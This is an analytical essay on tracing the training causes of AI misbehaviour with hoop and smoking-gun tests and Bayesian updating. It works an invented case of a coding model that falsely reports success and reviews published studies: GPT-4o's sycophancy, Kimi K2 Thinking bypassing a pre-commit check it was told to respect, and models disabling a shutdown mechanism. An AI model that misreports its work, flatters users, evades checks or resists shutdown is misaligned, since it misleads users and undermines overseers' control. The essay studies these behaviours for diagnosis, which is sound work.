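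Four kinds of record are likely to be useful. One clue can serve as a different test for each hypothesis, as the curried mutton did in "Silver Blaze".

| Clue | Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint showing the behavior | Flawed reward | Hoop: the behavior must not become common before the reward comes into use |
| First checkpoint showing the behavior | Fine-tuning data | Loose hoop: the checkpoint saved after fine-tuning should usually show it |
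| First checkpoint showing the behavior | Changed prompt or evaluation | Hoop: old checkpoints must show it too when retested |
| Reward scores on matched outputs | Flawed reward | Modest smoking gun: false reports score higher than honest ones |
| Data search | Fine-tuning data | Smoking gun if the examples share an unusual detail with the behavior, otherwise a straw in the wind |
| Data search | Pretraining data | Usually a straw in the wind, since a vast corpus contains a little of everything |
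| Change records | Changed prompt or evaluation | Hoop: something in the prompt, settings or scoring script must have changed |
| Change records | Software or hardware fault | Straw in the wind: the behavior begins at a restart or a software update |

Comparing checkpoints is already a familiar tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, mentions telling competing explanations apart as one use of such comparisons.

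The developers can use matched outputs to test whether the scoring procedure favors false reports. They take one failed task and write two final messages that differ only in whether they admit the failure. They score both with the procedure the run used, and repeat this for a few hundred tasks. If the false version regularly scores higher, the false claim is the reason, because everything else is the same. This doesn't show that the procedure rewarded false reports during training, however. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model actually produces, so the developers should also search the training log for false reports and check how they scored.

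A data search can miss a real cause or suggest a false one. If a pattern turns up by chance in one subset out of a hundred, a search of 1,053 subsets will find it in about ten that had nothing to do with the behavior. The dinner example was convincing because the model repeated a peculiar question that appeared many times in one collection. Wang recommends this kind of evidence, in which a detail of the outcome points to its cause. Finding "All tests passed" in the data would be much weaker evidence because the phrase is so common.

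Training data can cause a behavior that none of its examples show. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines how models learn patterns that their developers didn't mean to include in the data. One experiment varied the number of training examples in which a model rejected false statements, then measured how often the trained model rejected true ones. A search of the data for examples that reject true statements would have found nothing, even if the data had caused the behavior. Failing to find a behavior in the training data is therefore only weak evidence that the data didn't cause it.

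### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The developers consider three hypotheses about what first made false reports common: a new reward for coding tasks was flawed (prior 0.4), the fine-tuning data taught the habit (0.3), or a change in the evaluation revealed a habit that already existed (0.3).

Only one early checkpoint survives, saved after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. It makes no false reports under the current evaluation. We would expect this if the new reward caused the false reports, but it would be surprising if the behavior came from fine-tuning, and even more surprising if the model had always had it. The developers then score matched outputs and find that false reports received a higher reward.

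Finally, they check the log of outputs sampled throughout reinforcement learning and find that false reports were already becoming common before the new reward came into use.

| | Flawed reward | Fine-tuning data | Changed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a clean old checkpoint | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Probability that false reports earned more | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
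| **After two clues** | **0.98** | **0.01** | **0.01** |
| Probability that the rise came before the new reward | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **After three clues** | **0.89** | **0.07** | **0.04** |

We get the first set of results by multiplying down each column. The flawed reward scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216, the fine-tuning data 0.003 and the changed evaluation 0.0015. The flawed reward's share of the total is 0.216/0.2205, or 0.98.

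The third clue would rule out the flawed reward if the recorded date were certain, because a reward can't cause something that happened before anyone used it. The developers give the clue a probability of 0.05 under that hypothesis, rather than zero, because somebody may have recorded the wrong date. They give it 0.3 under each of the other two hypotheses, because fine-tuning data that left the old checkpoint clean might have had a delayed effect at almost any time, and the evaluation could also have changed at any time. So the clue favors each rival over the flawed reward by 6 to 1. Although the flawed reward has nearly failed a hoop test, it still has a probability of 89 per cent, because it was 72 times as probable as the fine-tuning data before this clue and is 12 times as probable after it.

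An engineer now remembers that the run had used an earlier environment (a set of practice tasks with its own scoring procedure) and that the new reward reused some of that procedure's code. If the earlier environment had the same flaw, it could have started the false reports. The developers think this hypothesis deserved a prior of 0.05 from the start, so they multiply the other priors by 0.95 to keep the total at 1. The three clues have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 under the new hypothesis.

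| | Flawed reward | Fine-tuning data | Changed evaluation | Earlier environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.38 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.05 |
| After two clues | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| After three clues | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The earlier environment, which nobody had listed as an explanation, is now the most probable one, and the new reward has fallen from 89 per cent to 29, although the evidence has not changed. The result does not depend much on the new prior, because the earlier environment would be more probable than the new reward with any prior above about 2.2 per cent.

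Developers who trusted the 89 per cent figure would have fixed the new reward but left the earlier environment unchanged, so the next model would probably have learned the same habit.

Treating the third clue as a strict hoop test would have eliminated the flawed reward and left the fine-tuning data with a two-thirds probability of being the cause. The developers would then have cleaned data that had nothing wrong with it.

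There was a warning, though not in the final probabilities, which have to add up to one however badly every hypothesis fits. After two clues, the three original hypotheses together implied that the third had a probability of only about

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.014 × 0.3 + 0.007 × 0.3 ≈ 0.055.

When the answer to a simple yes-or-no question was very unlikely given everything we believed, we should ask what is missing from our list of hypotheses. This works only for simple questions. The exact wording of an engineer's note is improbable under every hypothesis, so its improbability doesn't suggest that one is missing.

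The hypothesis about the earlier environment is also post hoc, since people looked for that environment because of the third clue. The developers can test the hypothesis against new evidence by scoring the matched outputs with the old environment's procedure. If false reports score no higher than honest ones, the hypothesis is much less likely to be true.

### When the computation itself went wrong

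Faults are easy to leave off the list because they often don't show up in the loss (the measure of error). *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. The system found 61 problems across five models and three sets of training software. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of these were in runs that had passed checks for stable training.

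Some faults produce quite specific behavior. When GLM-5.3-Flash was trained, the training software ignored the marker that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop. The training examples were fine, though someone who noticed the endless replies might reasonably have blamed the examples for being long-winded.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults by comparing two runs. Engineers at ByteDance start a suspect run and a reference run from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order and the same random choices. At each main operation, the system computes a short fingerprint of the numbers going in and coming out. It then lines up the fingerprints from the two runs and finds the first place where they differ by even a single bit.

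In one run on a thousand processors, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days changing settings without finding the cause. The cause was a bug that made the result depend on which of two operations finished first. The losses of the faulty run and a correct one were identical at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers estimated they could find this bug in 15 minutes with OpGuard. They have used the system on 20 failures in production, and it has also found 21 machines that were corrupting data despite passing the manufacturers' health checks.

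A mismatch is close to a smoking gun for the claim that something went wrong in the computation, but it is much weaker evidence that the fault caused the false reports. Random corruption can make a model worse in many ways, so it is unlikely to produce just one convenient false claim. A consistent software error, such as ignoring the end-of-reply marker, is a more plausible cause of a consistent behavior.

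But a consistent error is also the kind that comparing two runs is most likely to miss. The runs' numbers will match perfectly if both contain the same mistake, or if the reward is flawed and the computers apply it without error. Wen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the software's results with references it didn't produce.

A clean replay does not always rule out a fault in the original run either. Zhou and colleagues report a failure on 1,024 machines that disappeared when engineers replayed the run on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

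Replaying a large run is expensive, so it makes sense to try cheaper tests first. Wen and colleagues choose the cheapest test that could reject the current hypothesis. In one case, a run on eight machines, each with eight processors, stopped because it had requested far too much memory. The error reappeared on a single machine within about three minutes. The engineers then found an operation in the code whose memory use they could calculate, and their formula exactly matched all 16 requests in the logs. An exact match on 16 unusual numbers is hard to explain unless that operation was the cause.

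For the false reports, the developers could first retest an old checkpoint, then score the matched outputs, and then search the data. They would compare bits only if the behavior seemed to begin at a restart or on particular machines.

### Gaps between checkpoints and missing records

When a behavior first shows up in a checkpoint, we know only that it appeared sometime after the previous checkpoint. In the later part of the run that *No Second Run* describes, the checkpoints with published test results are mostly 15,000 steps apart. At about 33 million tokens (fragments of text) per step, the model read roughly half a trillion tokens between one and the next. If a new reward and a new dataset both arrived in that interval, we can't tell from the checkpoints which came before the rise in the behavior. Sampled outputs in the log may narrow the interval, as they did in the invented example.

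Saving a checkpoint just before each planned change, and making one change at a time, would help. Engineers often have good reasons not to do this. When an early version of the model sent too much work to a few of its internal parts, the team changed three settings together and later added two more adjustments. The problem became much less severe, but *No Second Run* acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate any one change's effect.

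Records can also be wrong about what happened. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, that was training other models. Three times it meant to continue from a trained checkpoint, but it gave the software the wrong folder and started from random weights instead. Correcting the path raised the result from 0 out of 50 to 12 out of 50. Anyone who had read only the plan would have believed that those runs began with a trained model. An engineer's stated plan is therefore a weak clue to how a run started, much weaker than a record of the weights the software loaded.

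Restarts are a common source of such errors. In *No Second Run*, resuming the run on a different arrangement of machines changed the order of the training data until the team fixed the problem. Wen and colleagues found five problems in which a resumed run differed from its checkpoint, none of which raised an error. In one, the software did not retain the step count, and the loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 per cent, whereas uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02 per cent.

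*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, recommends writing a report whenever a run dies. The report should give the symptom, the root cause, what had changed, the software versions, the random seeds and a hash of the evaluation script. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any character in the file does. Matching hashes would almost rule out a change to the evaluation script, although someone could still have altered the prompt. The guide says that the one thing that changed is usually the cause. That is a reasonable place to start, but in the invented example the obvious change was the new reward, which probably hadn't started the false reports.

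Outsiders may also wonder whether a log is genuine. *SciCheck* (2026) discusses proof-of-learning, a scheme in which a developer records checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier repeats part of the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could construct a log that passes this check for less than the cost of honest training. Repeating part of the training is therefore a good way to catch careless records but a weaker defense against deliberate fraud.

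### Who can see the evidence

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers spend too much effort patching finished models and too little asking why a model developed a behavior. They want researchers to study how training unfolds over time, which outsiders can do only when developers release checkpoints and datasets.

They also point out a confusion familiar from King, Keohane and Verba's election example. A researcher who asks which training examples were responsible for a behavior might mean the effect each example would have on average if we shuffled the data and trained again. Or she might mean the effect each example had on this particular model, given the order in which the examples were used, which is the question process tracing addresses. The two answers can differ because later examples tend to have more influence.

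An account by Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit AI institute, shows how much material outsiders need to trace a change in a model's behavior to its training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, wanted to know why preference training had made Ai2's model Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. It traced part of the change to particular pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the individual pairs, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and the evaluations. Ai2 publishes all of these and was promoting its own openness, but the list is plausible. Goodfire needed the pairs to search for the cause and the checkpoints to compare the model before and after preference training.

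When a developer keeps these records private, an outsider can test very few of the six explanations. If she can only chat with the finished model, she can vary the prompt to see whether the behavior depends on it, but she can't tell when the behavior began or what the reward favored. Employees can find out, but they may have written the reward themselves, and their company may prefer to blame data it bought from someone else. Outsiders could partly solve this problem by writing down the rival explanations and their predictions before employees open the logs. Outsiders might also be more likely to ask about an earlier environment that employees had forgotten.

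### Measuring the strength of clues

The probabilities in the invented example were not based on data. Unlike historians, developers can estimate such probabilities by training models with known causes and counting how often each clue appears.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) does this for one narrow question, whether a model was trained on text containing a hidden mark. When a tenth of the training text carried the mark, the test detected it in 73.4 per cent of models of a certain size, and it gave a false alarm for 1 per cent of models trained without the mark. These rates give the likelihood ratios without anyone having to judge them. A positive result has a ratio of 73.4, and a negative one has a ratio of 0.266/0.99, which divides the odds that the model was trained on marked text by about 3.7.

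For behaviors, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) may be the best starting point. It provides 56 models with 14 implanted behaviors, built to test methods of finding hidden behavior. In one behavior, which is close to our false reports, a model given an impossible programming problem writes code that only fits the given test cases and presents it as a complete solution. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. All of them were also trained not to confess, by one of two methods.

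Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an AI investigator could discover what each model was hiding. We already know the behavior and want to know where it came from, but their results offer a clue. With the most successful tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text, the investigator included the right behavior among its ten guesses in 58 per cent of attempts overall. For the two groups of models trained on documents, the rates were 86.6 and 82.6 per cent. All four groups are the same size, so the models trained on demonstrations must have averaged about 31 per cent.

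Suppose we know that a model learned its behavior in one of these two ways, and we give it to the same investigator without saying what the behavior is. If the investigator finds the behavior, the odds that the model learned it from documents rise by a factor of 84.6/31.4, or about 2.7. If the investigator fails, those odds fall by a factor of about 4.5. This is a weak clue, and repeated attempts on the same model would not be independent, but we can calculate its strength from counted results.

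We can't use the collection to measure how strong the clues in the invented example are, because none of the collection's models learned their behavior from a flawed reward in reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors deliberately implanted through narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge by accident. Clues measured on such models could look stronger than they would be in a real investigation.

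A better collection would include several models for each of the six explanations, with all their checkpoints and logs. Investigators who didn't know the causes would work through the records, and the experimenters would count how often each clue turned up under each cause. Some of the models should have a cause that isn't on the investigators' list. That would show how often investigators notice that their list is incomplete, which was the most important step in the invented example.

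Even a large collection of models could support only modest likelihood ratios. Suppose a clue never appears in 28 models whose behavior came from fine-tuning data. Its probability under that explanation could still be 10 per cent, because at that rate all 28 models would lack the clue about 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a thousand would require training about 3,000 models.

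## Three published investigations read through the tests

We invented the coding model that made false reports, but AI developers have published a few investigations of behaviors in real models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has explained how its models came to mention goblins so often and why one of them began to flatter users. A separate group of researchers has studied what leads a model to take shortcuts that break its instructions. None of these investigators sorted their evidence into the four tests, so the labels here are ours, and another reader might classify some of the clues differently.

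### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody found this especially alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and the company looked for a cause.

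ChatGPT allowed users to choose a personality for it. One of these, called Nerdy, came with a prompt telling the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Nerdy responses were only 2.5 per cent of the total, but they contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

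OpenAI's explanation has three links. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality also favored answers with creatures in them. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt. Finally, staff used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. The main rival explanations are that the model picked up a general internet trend, and that the Nerdy prompt, rather than training, produced the goblins.

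| Clue | Test |
|---|---|
| Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses | Hoop test that a general internet trend fails |
| The Nerdy reward favored answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked | Modest smoking gun for the first link |
| During training, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Hoop test that the second link passes and the prompt explanation fails |
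| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words | Hoop test that the third link passes |
| Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality | Another hoop test that the prompt explanation fails |

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly, which is convincing against the simplest version of the trend explanation. But the trend might have been strongest in the playful, geeky writing that the Nerdy prompt asks for, in which case the prompt would have brought it out. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also be more likely to ask about fantasy games, where goblins are on topic. The concentration is a reason to investigate the Nerdy personality, but it doesn't establish whether the training, the prompt or the users were responsible.

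### The reward for being nerdy

The audit of the rewards is better evidence about training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

If creatures made no difference to the reward, it should favor them in about half the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, of which 16 would have favored the creatures. A fair coin tossed 21 times lands heads 16 or more times only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and the same percentage would be even less likely with more datasets.

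However, the Nerdy reward was presumably one of several that Codex examined. If Codex had examined twenty rewards that neither favoured nor penalised goblins, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would appear to favour them this strongly. The clue still counts because OpenAI already suspected the personality training before it ran the comparison, so a coincidence would have had to occur in that particular reward rather than in any of the twenty.

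The comparison also differs from the matched outputs in our invented investigation, where the two messages were identical except for one claim. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the higher scores may have been for the playfulness, as the designers intended, and the goblin may have made no difference.

This difference matters less for explaining the habit than for fixing it. Reinforcement learning tends to make everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not contribute to the score. The answers also came from the training process itself, so we know that the model produced them and that the reward scored them. But if goblins merely come along with playfulness, the next reward for playfulness could bring them back.

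Together with the concentration in Nerdy responses, this makes a good case for the first link. But the 76.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the rise the reward produced. OpenAI's account also gives no date for the reward's first use. If "goblin" was already becoming more common before then, something else must have started the habit, even if the reward later made it worse. The flawed reward in our invented case nearly failed this same hoop test.

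### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it doesn't directly explain the third of all goblin mentions that came from other conversations. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion.

This is compatible with the heavy concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses. If mentions rise from 2 to 6 per hundred answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 2 to 6 per ten thousand without it, both rates have tripled, but goblins are still a hundred times as common in Nerdy answers.

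The parallel rise is strong evidence that the prompt isn't the whole explanation, because a fixed prompt can't explain why goblins appear more often later in training. It is weaker evidence that the habit spread from one kind of conversation to the other. If some other part of the training had made the model more likely to mention creatures in general, both rates would also have risen, probably in about the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the evidence as a whole suggests transfer from the Nerdy training, and the reward audit makes that more plausible than an unknown common source. Records from a period of training with no Nerdy tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. If mentions kept rising at the same rate during that period, the Nerdy reward could hardly be the main cause.

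Other researchers have begun to study this kind of transfer in deliberate experiments. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning dataset made by giving a small model the first words of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to mention goblins in every answer. Such experiments can show how easily a habit moves between contexts, which would help us judge how surprising the parallel rise is, but they can't establish that the habit moved this way in OpenAI's own models.

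The third link has the least support. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Finding none would have seriously weakened the idea that recycled answers carried the habit forward. But any large collection of chatbot conversations will contain some uses of these words, for instance because people ask for fairy tales. It would be more informative to know whether the words were more common in model-written examples than in human-written ones.

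The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A single batch of data about goblins wouldn't explain the mentions of pigeons, but a reward for playful metaphors would, as would any other source of whimsical prose.

### What happened when the goblins were removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. We would expect this drop whether the Nerdy training or the Nerdy prompt was responsible, because retiring the personality also removed its prompt. If Nerdy users had started getting ordinary responses, with ordinary numbers of goblins, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent without any change to the model's weights.

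GPT-5.5 provides a better test. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This increase is very hard to explain if the prompt alone caused the habit, but easy to explain if the habit came from training, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The increase doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the fine-tuning data.

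OpenAI has since removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. This is a sensible fix, but making both changes makes the cause hard to identify, since either could explain a later fall in goblin mentions. OpenAI reports no retraining in which it removed only the reward. I think its explanation is probably right about the reward and plausible about the rest, but the title claims a little more than the evidence supports.

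### Goblins that someone put there

Goodfire, the company that traced harmful answers to Olmo's preference data, later used goblins to check its method. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to predict what a model will learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers before it is trained on them. The method passes each pair through the model and records which internal concepts become active, such as a concept for fiction or for flattery. If a concept is much more active in the preferred answers, training should push the model towards it. Researchers can then look up the pairs responsible. Goodfire reports that these predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). The technical details are in a longer paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026).

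To test the method on a known cause, the researchers put goblins into some of the answers in a preference dataset. After training on it, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated conversations. The method identified the goblins in the data, and Goodfire removed their effect.

The result shows that goblins in preference data can spread to unrelated conversations, which makes OpenAI's account somewhat more believable. But it is evidence about the method, not about what happened at OpenAI, where the suspected source was a reward used in reinforcement learning. A habit that appears in half of all responses should also be much easier to trace than one so rare that it didn't alarm staff at first. We also can't estimate from a single success how often the method would miss a real cause or identify the wrong data as the cause.

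Another of Goodfire's findings suggests that developers may miss a behavior because an average hides it. The researchers had expected preference training to make a model more sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree with users), but their overall measure showed almost no change. Yet the trained model praised users' pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics, while the earlier version had responded neutrally. OpenAI had a more public problem of the same kind a year earlier.

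### Several changes at once in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something had gone wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

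OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives essentially one reason, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thought that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales".

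One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes could do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. The flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind after one change and 0.2 behind after two, but with all three it is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to make flattery more common. Removing any one change would have prevented this, so each was necessary, just as Maria's certificate and her experience were both necessary for her to beat the runner-up.

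This is a coherent explanation, but another one fits the published evidence about as well. Perhaps the thumbs-up reward was worth 1.2 points by itself and the other changes contributed nothing. To choose between them, we would need to know how sycophantic the model was with each change alone:

| Explanation | Feedback reward only | Other changes only | All the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback reward was enough | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic |
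| Only the combination was enough | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Either would have been enough | Sycophantic | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

The public saw only the last column, where all three explanations make the same prediction. Restoring the old version gave strong evidence that something in the update was to blame, but it undid every change at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm before the old model returned, but that only shows that instructions could suppress the behavior, whatever training had produced it.

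OpenAI normally tests adjustments independently before combining them, but those tests don't fill in the middle columns because, as the company admits, its checks before release included no evaluation for sycophancy. The feedback reward could have caused the whole problem and still have looked beneficial enough to pass. If OpenAI kept the single-change versions, the easiest way to separate the explanations would be to test those versions for sycophancy.

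The tests with users were even less help. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of people, who seemed to like it, but we would expect that whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering. Worse, one of the measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal that the update had trained the model to earn, so it could hardly reveal that the signal was misleading.

Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. This was a straw in the wind, since testers may have vague doubts about a good model, and several were more worried about its tone than about flattery. The company launched anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Every other clue was about equally likely whether or not the model flattered people, so even a weak clue pointing toward flattery deserved more attention than it got.

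Only two published clues help separate the effects of the changes. The first is that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. This makes the new reward a plausible cause, but it is a general tendency, and OpenAI did not show that it affected this run. The second is that OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly, so memory is a less likely cause of a change that so many users noticed at once. Neither clue is strong, so the second post is right to call its conclusion an early assessment.

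### Asking what drove an action

Both of OpenAI's investigations started from a behavior that was easy to describe, but sometimes the description is itself in dispute. An AI model that deletes the code that monitors it may have been trying to make a program run faster, without recognizing what the code was for, or it may have been escaping supervision. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 article, calls the first a mistake and the second misalignment. It defines an action as misaligned if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

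The researchers call their work model forensics. They want to settle this question before choosing a remedy. It also makes sense to settle it before searching the training records. If the model had only misread a file name, developers who assumed it was escaping supervision could spend months looking for the training that taught it to do so.

The article lists ten worrying behaviors that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one that looked like self-preservation, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow it. The instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and the behavior disappeared when the investigators made clear which took priority.

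The same group's paper, *Model Incrimination*, follows a two-step protocol. First, the investigators read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to form hypotheses. Then they test those hypotheses, mainly by editing the prompt or the environment and seeing whether the behavior changes.

The order matters because the chain of thought does not always accurately show what produced the action. The investigators treat it much as a careful historian treats a minister's memoirs, as a good source of ideas to check against other evidence. Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so they rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

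In the second step, investigators have an advantage over historians, because a finished model comes close to meeting the assumptions of Holland's scientific solution. They can restart it from the same weights as often as they like, with one sentence of the prompt changed, and it retains nothing from the last attempt. Its answers still vary by chance, so investigators have to compare rates over many attempts, which gives them what King, Keohane and Verba called the mean effect. They can't as easily vary the training that produced the weights.

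### One reason at a time can mislead

An earlier report by two members of the group, Aditya and Gerson, shows that even this kind of experiment needs care when several causes are involved. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. While working on it, the model came across a document revealing that the main client was using the company's product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in the email in 65 per cent of attempts, but in none when the investigators replaced the document with a mundane one.

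They then removed possible reasons for the disclosure one at a time. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, cutting the disclosure rate from 65 per cent to 35. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors changed it by only about ten points. Removing several reasons together cut it to about 3 per cent.

Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once several of the other reasons were gone. Until then, stronger reasons had been enough to keep the rate up, which hid the country's influence. An investigator who tested only one change at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, changes that were harmless individually may have caused a problem together.

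The model's own explanations would not have shown which reasons mattered most. It endorsed many reasons at once, and it did not cite the ethical ones most often, although removing them had the largest effect. Aditya and Gerson also found that the model disclosed its concerns 88 per cent of the time when writing to the company's board but only 23 per cent of the time when writing to a regulator, which a simple wish to expose wrongdoing would not predict.

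### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The group's clearest example of the protocol involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The investigators asked it to set up an automatic check that would run before anyone saved a change to a software library, then add one small file and save it. The check looks for type errors, which are places where the code handles the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. The library already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving its own work.

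The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of attempts. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or that the model's own approach was more proper than the user's.

One hypothesis was that the model tends to avoid work, which the investigators call laziness. They count laziness as a motivation, by which they mean a simple factor that helps explain behavior in many different contexts, not a feeling of reluctance. The main rival hypothesis was that the model had wrongly concluded that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors.

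If the model used workarounds to avoid work, they should become rarer as the number of errors falls. The rate did fall smoothly when the investigators reduced the errors. This is a fairly demanding hoop test, because a model that had misread its instructions should have misread them just as often with twenty errors as with two hundred. But it doesn't rule out every kind of mistake, since a sensible programmer might fix twenty errors without asking and still think that rewriting two hundred lines of somebody else's code went beyond the job.

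The investigators next tested that possibility by describing the situation in the third person and asking the model what should be done. If it believed that the errors should be left alone, it should have said so at least some of the time, but it never did. The mistake hypothesis therefore failed a hoop test.

How much this counts depends on whether a model's answers to questions reflect what it does during a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between the two in another model. It continued a simulated cyberattack in situations where, when asked, it said the attack would harm real people. A model could likewise know in the abstract that someone ought to fix the errors and still fail to apply this to its own work. That would be an odd mistake, but not clearly disobedience.

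### Looking for a cover-up

The investigators then asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. If so, they thought, it should try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would reveal it. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose the narrow review more often after taking one than after fixing all the errors. They found no such difference.

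They treat this as weak evidence that the model was innocent. It might have suspected that it was being tested, or failed to see that the narrow review would protect it. It might also have knowingly ignored the user's wishes but been unwilling to hide it, as many employees do. As with an empty archive, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely we were to find something if it was there.

Suppose we start at even odds that the model knew the user would disapprove, and assume that a model that didn't know would show no preference for the narrow review. If a model that did know had only a 0.3 chance of giving itself away in this test, finding nothing lowers the probability that it knew from 50 per cent to

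0.7 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 41 per cent.

If the chance was 0.9, the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

The investigators suggest estimating that chance by trying the test on models known to be guilty. We could instruct a model to take the workaround and conceal it, then see how often it picks the narrow review. If it rarely did, we would know the test was bad at catching guilty models. The estimate would be rough, because an instructed model might behave differently from one that picked up the habit in training, but it would be better than a guess.

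The article also describes a harder exercise in which two models' records show the same bad action, taken for different reasons. One model is supposed to repay a friend but is told to send the $500 to an account whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. The other repays the friend, and the experimenters then alter its records so that the wrong address appears everywhere, as if it had been given that address from the start. Investigators' reports should incriminate the first model and clear the second. If they often accused the wrong one, we would have good reason to distrust their reports on cases where nobody knows the answer.

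The investigators conclude that Kimi K2 Thinking does tend to avoid work and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they say they could easily be wrong. The first conclusion seems well supported. The falling rate of workarounds, the third-person answers and the remarks in the chain of thought all fit it, and they are different enough that a single flaw is unlikely to have produced all three.

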